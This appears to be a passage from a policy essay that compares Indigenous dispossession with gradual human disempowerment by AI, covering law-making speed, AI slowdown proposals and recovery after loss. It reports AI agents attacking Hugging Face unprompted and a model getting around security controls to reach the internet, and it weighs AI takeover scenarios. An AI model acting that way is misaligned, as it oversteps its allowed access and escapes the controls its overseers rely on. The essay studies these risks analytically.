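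Institutions can respond, as Australia's Fair Work Commission is doing. From 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare documents for the tribunal must disclose it and check the content (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, *Mopping up AI Slop*, 2026). The Commission is also building an AI tool to check enterprise agreements for problems before a member decides whether to approve them. Its most promising experiment doesn't depend on AI. Staff try to contact both sides in suitable disputes within 14 days and settle them informally. Early results suggest that many cases end quickly, but the tribunal has given no figures for the time saved.

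### Laws passed in weeks

Legislatures can move much faster than a 15-year negotiation suggests. In March 1933 the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, more than 300 pages long, in six days. Some human steps are evidently slow only because nobody is in a hurry, so four years of consultation and votes is not a fixed minimum.

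These laws were easier to pass than a treaty, though, because the governments wanted them and could carry them out without a second party's consent, which a treaty requires. A protective movement usually has to persuade a government to do something it does not yet want to do.

Emergency laws can also work against the weaker side. On 21 June 2007 the Australian government announced an emergency response to child abuse in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. The legislation became law on 17 August, eight weeks later. It gave the government compulsory five-year leases over dozens of Aboriginal townships. It also suspended, for these measures, the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975, which in 1988 had kept Queensland's parliament from ending the *Mabo* case. The communities had little chance to object, because the government skipped most of the consultation that would have slowed it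 down.

An emergency also speeds up lawmaking only if people recognize it as one. A bank run or an epidemic has a visible start, whereas people could lose influence to AI while their wages were still rising. A serious accident or attack involving AI might well lead to a law within weeks, but that law would probably address the accident or attack and do little to settle who makes decisions in ministries and large companies.

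### The other side's tools

Governments and companies get the same tools as the people making claims against them. In Shah and Levy's data, cases in which the parties had lawyers also generated more docket entries, up 23% per case. If a nation can produce an expert report in a week, a provincial government can produce its rebuttal in a week, and the judge has two more documents to read. In a dispute, an AI company might have better tools than the other side, since these companies use their best models internally before releasing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it an open question how widely available the most capable systems will be.

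The same AI tools could still help the weaker side more. A provincial government already has a legal department, while AI may give a nation of a few hundred people its first affordable expert help. If AI had cheaply done much of the work that Canadian nations used to borrow money for, they would have found it easier to walk away from a poor offer. That might have improved the terms even if it did not shorten the talks.

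In the federal courts, people without lawyers now file more than they used to, but they still win outright in under 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. The share that settle rose only from about 20% to 23%.

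## Acting earlier, slowing AI, or recovering afterwards

AI tools might shorten a 15-year treaty negotiation to about ten years, which would still be far too slow for a three-year transition. Besides shortening $P$, people could meet the condition $P \le H + L$ by starting sooner, which lengthens the head start $H$, or by slowing AI down, which lengthens $H$, the loss time $L$ or both. If those fail, they could try to recover what they had lost, as most Indigenous nations have had to do.

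### How long people keep the power to protect themselves

People facing AI already have the votes, property and access to courts that Indigenous nations spent generations trying to win, and some are now suing AI companies. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, links to a report of a lawsuit that aims to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI.

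But the condition assumes that people can use these powers as well in the last year of a transition as in the first, and the history of Hawaii suggests they can't. In the 1880s Native Hawaiians had their own monarch, legislature and courts, and treaties with the major powers. Planters of mostly American and European descent ran the sugar industry that the kingdom's economy depended on. In July 1887 an armed militia forced King Kalākaua to sign a constitution that gave most of his power to his cabinet and set a property requirement that kept most Native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. His successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, tried to replace that constitution in January 1893, and a group of businessmen overthrew her while US marines stood in the streets of Honolulu. In 1897 more than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation by the United States, and the annexation treaty failed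 in the Senate. Congress annexed the islands the next year anyway, by a resolution that needed only a simple majority in each house.

Native Hawaiians' economic power began slipping around 1850, when the kingdom turned its land into private property and let foreigners buy it. They kept their votes and courts for decades after losing their economic base, then lost their legal power in 11 years.

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts something similar for AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make governments less dependent on soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and better able to predict and stop unrest before it becomes a threat. Elections could continue while this happens.

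Let $k$ be the share of the loss time during which people can still win protection. The condition then becomes

$$P \le H + kL.$$

Nobody knows the real value of $k$, but if it is one half, for example, a ten-year lawsuit has to begin five years before a ten-year transition starts, and a 15-year negotiation ten years before. Under the earlier formula, the lawsuit could begin when the transition did. For a three-year transition, the lawsuit has to begin eight and a half years before the start and the negotiation thirteen and a half.

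Norway is a reason to think $k$ could be fairly high. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it did not become the kind of rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so rules made before a windfall may survive it. But Norway is a mild test, because most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and AI might change that.

### How fast AI law has moved

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

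The European Union's AI Act fits his comparison. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Member states agreed their version in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators then spent much of 2023 working out rules for the large models behind such chatbots. The act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect six months later, but the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, lending, policing and courts, were not due to apply until August 2026.

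The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after companies and officials said that the technical standards were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay took eight months to adopt, compared with more than three years for the act itself.

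| Law | Proposed | Became law | Main duties apply | Years from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 |
| Illinois, AI in employment (HB 3773) | February 2023 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 2.9 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 |

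The American states moved faster. California's figure makes it look slightly faster than it was, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. If we count from the introduction of that bill, California took almost two years.

The quick laws also require less. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but neither law limits what a company or ministry may hand over to AI. The Illinois law comes closer, since it requires employers to tell workers when AI plays a part in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and bans discriminatory uses. The AI Act probably has the strongest protection for human influence of any of these laws. It requires that the people supervising a high-risk system can disregard its output or stop it, but this is one of the duties the EU postponed.

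For a law that protects influence, $P$ looks closer to seven years than to one. Seven years would fit inside a decade-long transition if people kept their power to the end, but if they kept it only for the first half ($k = 1/2$), they would have to begin two years before the transition started. The EU began in 2021, so it has a head start on almost any forecast of when AI will transform the economy, as long as it doesn't postpone the duties again.

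In the United States, Congress could override some state AI laws. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether it should. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI development.

### Slowing settlers and slowing AI

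Dispossessed peoples could rarely slow settlement, and the delays they won tended to be short. In 1763 nations around the Great Lakes, including the followers of the Odawa leader Pontiac, captured eight British forts. Britain was deep in debt and wanted no more frontier wars, so that October it forbade settlement west of a line along the Appalachians. Settlers crossed the line anyway, and land speculators lobbied to move it. Britain formally moved it in 1768, after five years, when it bought land as far as the Ohio River from the Haudenosaunee at Fort Stanwix, although the Shawnee and others hunted there.

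The pause on the Mackenzie Valley pipeline in the 1970s worked better than Britain's attempt to keep settlers out of Kentucky, and it gave the Inuvialuit time to sign an agreement. The pipeline companies could not start building without the government's permission, whereas officials in London had no practical way to remove families who had already settled.

For now, AI resembles the pipeline more than the frontier, because only a few companies can build the most capable systems and their data centres are hard to hide. Some of these companies are even asking for a slowdown.

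Efforts to slow AI began in earnest in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that AI companies had no formal agreement of that kind.

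Employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted its phrase as his goal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI now helps build its own successors, which has sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

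Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can check what the company is really doing. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because such agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei does not want training to stop. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

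Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including both of these, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

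Both companies went further on 30 November. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic says it has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a longer waiting period, and let regulators block a model whose safeguards lag behind its abilities.

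OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. It is the closest of these proposals to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the others would slow AI down but still let it reach the same capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing new models, including two from Anthropic in November.

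### How much time this buys

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays using a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. All the figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, set by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
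| Waiting period of 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Not estimated separately |

The six-week delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues while the run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the time gained. But the first row generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

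In the first row, about two months of the gain come from a later start, and the other 1.5 to 3 months come from a longer transition. None of the protective processes measured so far would fit into five extra months. Even California's law took about nine months from introduction to signature, and five months would make little difference to a treaty negotiation.

Amodei's extra year or two would be more useful. It could be long enough for a law like New York's, but not for another AI Act. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate a deal with China. If the negotiations fail, he would have it resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

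These delays also limit only what AI can do. A waiting period at Anthropic does not stop an insurance company from replacing its claims department with a model that is already on sale. If the best models stopped improving, people would still lose some influence as firms made fuller use of them. Preventing that would require limits on delegation as well as a slowdown in research.

### Objections to slowing

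The most common objection to slowing AI is competition from China. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. If American progress stopped and Chinese progress continued, China would catch up by the summer of 2027.

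ChinaTalk disputes this picture, arguing that Chinese companies move quickly partly by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might stay the same. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are reasoned estimates that no country has tested. They suggest that the United States could slow down on its own for some months, and perhaps for a year. They give little support for slowing down alone for many years, and for a slowdown that long, Lifland's case for a deal with China seems right.

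The sociologist's question of who benefits is also fair. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it has since done. Similarly, Britain could hardly have relied on land speculators to guard the Appalachian line. Still, Anthropic has taken some steps that slowed it down while its competitors were free to carry on, and Lifland, who does not trust companies to weigh their own risks, supports Amodei's proposals for outside testing and compulsory evaluators. Karpf's objection is strong against voluntary accords but much weaker against laws that a company favours.

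In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That assumption matters for how long a slowdown should last, because someone who already believes careful work will be enough has little reason to ask for more than a year or two.

Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, a ten-year pause would also mean that many people die who could have been saved. Advocates of a long slowdown therefore have to argue that not slowing down would do greater and lasting harm. Whether the harm would last depends on whether people could recover their influence later.

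### What late recovery depended on

Indigenous nations have regained some of what they lost, mostly long after losing it. At least three things made this possible: they still existed as peoples, someone had kept a record of what they once held, and the courts still followed their own law.

**Survival as a people** meant more than having living descendants. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray River in south-eastern Australia, claimed native title in 1994, two years after *Mabo*. The trial judge accepted that many of the claimants descended from the area's original inhabitants, but he rejected the claim in 1998 because he found that their ancestors had stopped observing their traditional laws by the end of the nineteenth century. The High Court upheld his decision in 2002. Dispossession had broken the continuity they had to prove. They have since recovered something by negotiation,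 including a 2010 agreement with the state of Victoria to manage a national park jointly.

**Records**, both written and spoken, later served as evidence in claims for land or compensation. The Senate hid 18 California treaties until 1905, but they later helped support a claim that won about $5 million, after deductions, in 1944. In the Yorta Yorta case, the judge gave more weight to a nineteenth-century grazier's memoir than to the claimants' own accounts. Canadian courts treated oral histories in much the same way until 1997, when the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in a case brought by the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en that judges must give them proper weight.

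Old promises kept some value because **courts were bound by their own law**. In 1795 the state of New York bought about 100,000 acres from the Oneida without the federal approval that the law required. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that the Oneida could still sue over the sale. The Oneida later bought back some of the land on the open market and argued that they governed it again and owed no property tax to the city of Sherrill. In 2005 the Court ruled against them by eight to one, reasoning that too much time had passed and that the people now living there had settled expectations. A legal claim can survive for two centuries, but the delay can limit what a successful claimant recovers.

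The AI scenarios would affect these conditions differently.

| Condition | Fast transition (3 years) | Decade-long transition | Slow transition (30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to take the work back | Almost everyone who did it is alive and remembers how | Many have retired, and few have trained to replace them | Hardly anyone has done it without AI |
| Records of how people governed | Recent and complete, if people can still reach them | Mostly intact | Decades old, and harder to apply |
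| Law from before the loss | Almost unchanged, but possibly unenforced | Partly rewritten | Largely rewritten, step by step |

An attempt to recover soon after a fast loss is more likely to succeed than a late attempt after a slow one. Congress restored federal recognition of the Menominee 19 years after voting to end it, while people who had governed the tribe before were still alive. A country that lost control of its ministries to AI in three years would still have millions of people who knew how to run them. After thirty years of gradual loss, it would have almost no such people, and its own parliament would have amended its laws in favour of AI.

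The Lakota won their case over the Black Hills because the United States had broken a treaty, but a court would have nothing to put right if a loss happened slowly through lawful steps. Laws passed now could therefore help people recover what they lose, even if those laws fail to prevent the loss. The treaties of the 1850s did not protect fishing rights in Washington State from decades of restrictions, but Judge Boldt could enforce those rights in 1974 because the tribes had insisted on writing them down. A constitutional right to have a person decide certain questions might likewise fail during an AI transition but still give people grounds for a claim afterwards.

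The fast column is too optimistic about enforcement. A three-year transition would probably end with AI systems far more capable than people, and an unchanged constitution gives people little protection if the police and the army are machines that obey somebody else. But machines built to follow the law might carry out a court judgment more faithfully than Georgia did in 1832. The outcome depends on who controls the systems and how well their developers trained them, and we can't predict it from the history of settler states.

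### When a loss is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes people's influence at a given moment, which it treats as a value between 0 and 1, from the chance that they will keep or regain it. The first can be low without the second being low. In 1900 the Lakota had almost no influence over their own government, let alone that of the United States, and many officials expected Native peoples to disappear. Anyone estimating the Lakota's chance of recovering self-government then would have put it near zero, which was too low.

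The paper therefore calls for evidence that a loss was permanent, not just severe or long. It also warns that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so elections alone would not show that they could still change course.

For AI, the evidence would have to show why people could never regain their influence. Many past regimes gave way because officials refused orders or crowds forced concessions, so part of the explanation would be that people could no longer do either. Some colonized peoples could also appeal to outside authorities. The Nisga'a petitioned London when the province refused them, the Cherokees appealed from Georgia to a federal court, and Indigenous delegates took their case to Geneva when their own governments would not listen. If every government lost control to AI at once, people would have no outside authority to appeal to.

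That argument suggests the loss of power would be permanent, but doesn't prove it. Governments will probably adopt AI at different speeds, so some might keep people in charge long enough to help the others. The AI systems that hold power might also be willing to give some of it back. But the argument does show that the usual routes to recovery would be closed or much narrower, which is a good reason not to rely on them.

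Indigenous recoveries have also been partial. Even the Nisga'a treaty, one of the successes, returned only about 8% of the land the nation claimed. The paper's standard is meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, and no Indigenous nation in North America has regained anything like its former share of influence over the continent. If humanity recovered from AI on similar terms, people would govern themselves in some places, and something else would decide most of what happened elsewhere.

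### Losing power and living well

Relative disempowerment might not be so bad, since most people already have very little influence over the direction of civilisation. One vote almost never decides an election, and the citizens of Luxembourg live well without steering the world economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment could come with rapid growth, less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But they argue that it would still be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards goals they chose. Someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and family might reasonably not be persuaded.

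Lotz cites reporting that a number of Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority over to superintelligent systems and do not want to fight to keep it. Amodei disputes the reporting and has rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI.

The comfortable version depends on whoever holds power staying generous. The Osage had wealth but no security against those in power. They bought a reservation in what is now Oklahoma in the 1870s, and when Congress divided it into plots in 1906, they kept the rights to the oil underneath in common. By the early 1920s they were among the richest people per head in the world. In 1921 Congress required many of them to have guardians, usually local white lawyers and businessmen, until they could prove they were competent to manage their own money. Guardians stole millions of dollars, and at least two dozen Osage were murdered,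 some for their shares of the oil income. In 1925 Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting those shares.

AI systems need not be greedy, and a well-designed one might be a far better guardian than the Oklahoma lawyers who served as guardians to the Osage. But the Osage could not dismiss a bad guardian themselves and had to wait for Congress to change the law. People who live well under AI would be in the same position if they had lost the means to replace it. If they kept those means, they would not be permanently disempowered under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, however much of the daily work of government they had handed over.
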